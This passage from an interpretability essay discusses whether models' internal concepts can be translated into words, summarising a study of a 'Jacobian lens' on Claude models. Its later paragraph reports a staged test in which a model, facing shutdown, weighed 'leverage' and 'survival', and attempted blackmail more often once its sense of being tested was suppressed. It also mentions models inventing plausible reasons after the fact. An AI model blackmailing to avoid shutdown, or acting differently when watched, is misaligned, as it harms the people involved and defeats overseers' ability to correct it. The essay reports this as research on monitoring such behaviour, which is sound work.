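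These cases show that a model can be accurate even when nobody can describe the features it uses, including in fields with a century of specialist vocabulary. The orbit model didn't appear to use Newton's law even though its predictions were nearly perfect. A strong version of the convergence argument, that every sufficiently accurate model must contain the concepts people use for the same task, is therefore wrong. Wentworth's hypothesis is still compatible with this result, because a model that only predicts the next position doesn't need the force for anything else.

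These cases are perhaps most useful as a warning about how to check translations. Predictions from the amount of tumour beside fat are nearly as accurate as the colorectal cancer model's, but they do not match its scores for individual patients, so someone who compared only overall accuracy could easily conclude that the translation was complete. The same problem is more dangerous with the direct translator and the human simulator, because they agree on every question that people can check. Researchers who study scientific predictors can at least use known outcomes, new patients and altered images to find such disagreements.

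### What a language model can put into words

General models might seem easier to translate because we can ask them what they have noticed. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) examines how much of their internal activity several of Anthropic's Claude models can report.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in activity at one layer would, on average, change the words the model produces at that point or later. If h is the activity at some layer and h_final is the activity at the last one, the lens calculates

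J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

over a thousand varied texts. Multiplying h by J, and then by the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activity into words, gives every word in the vocabulary a score. The highest-scoring words are those that the activity makes the model ready to use, even if it never does so.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Similar swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of 50 two-step questions with Claude Sonnet 4.5. These swaps are much stronger evidence than a list of plausible words, because they show that the model uses what the lens reads.

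The lens can put into words at most 10% of the activity's total variance, but that part is unusually important for what the model says. The researchers split the activity associated with a concept into a part that matched words and a remainder. The part that matched words carried only 6–7% of the variance. Yet when they swapped in that part from another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

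Variance measures the size of activity, not the amount of knowledge, so the 90% figure does not mean that 90% of what the model knows is beyond translation. Much of the activity outside the wordlike part seems to concern grammar and other routine processing. Information can also move into the wordlike part when a task requires it. When the model continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, it broke the lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered correctly. Changing those numbers changed the stated length but not where the model broke its lines.

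The scientific predictors are probably more like the line breaks than the spider question. Suppressing the strongest wordlike activity severely reduced the model's ability to answer two-step questions but hardly affected simple classifications, such as whether a text was positive or negative. A general model could therefore learn to tell men's retinas from women's without representing the reason in words. If asked for a reason, it might then make up a plausible one based on what people have written about retinas, as a human simulator would.

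The study offers some hope of translating goals, or at least the considerations behind an action. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails that gave it a chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Before it wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers suppressed a set of words like these, the model said it was being tested in 3% of responses, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, up from none. The words therefore revealed something that influenced the model's behaviour. However, Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised harmful behaviour might bypass this part of the activity, as the line breaks did.

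The lens also has a limitation that matters more for superhuman concepts, which is that it can only score entries in the model's existing vocabulary, mostly single words or fragments of words. A concept that nobody has named would appear as a mixture of familiar words or not at all, much as an unfamiliar pattern in a protein model matches nothing in a database of known biology. Researchers could investigate this by training a general model on a task where people can already measure part of the signal, such as predicting sex from retinal photographs. They could then check whether the lens shows words for the known differences, and whether removing them lowers the model's accuracy. Any remaining accuracy would put a rough upper limit on how much of the signal the lens had missed.
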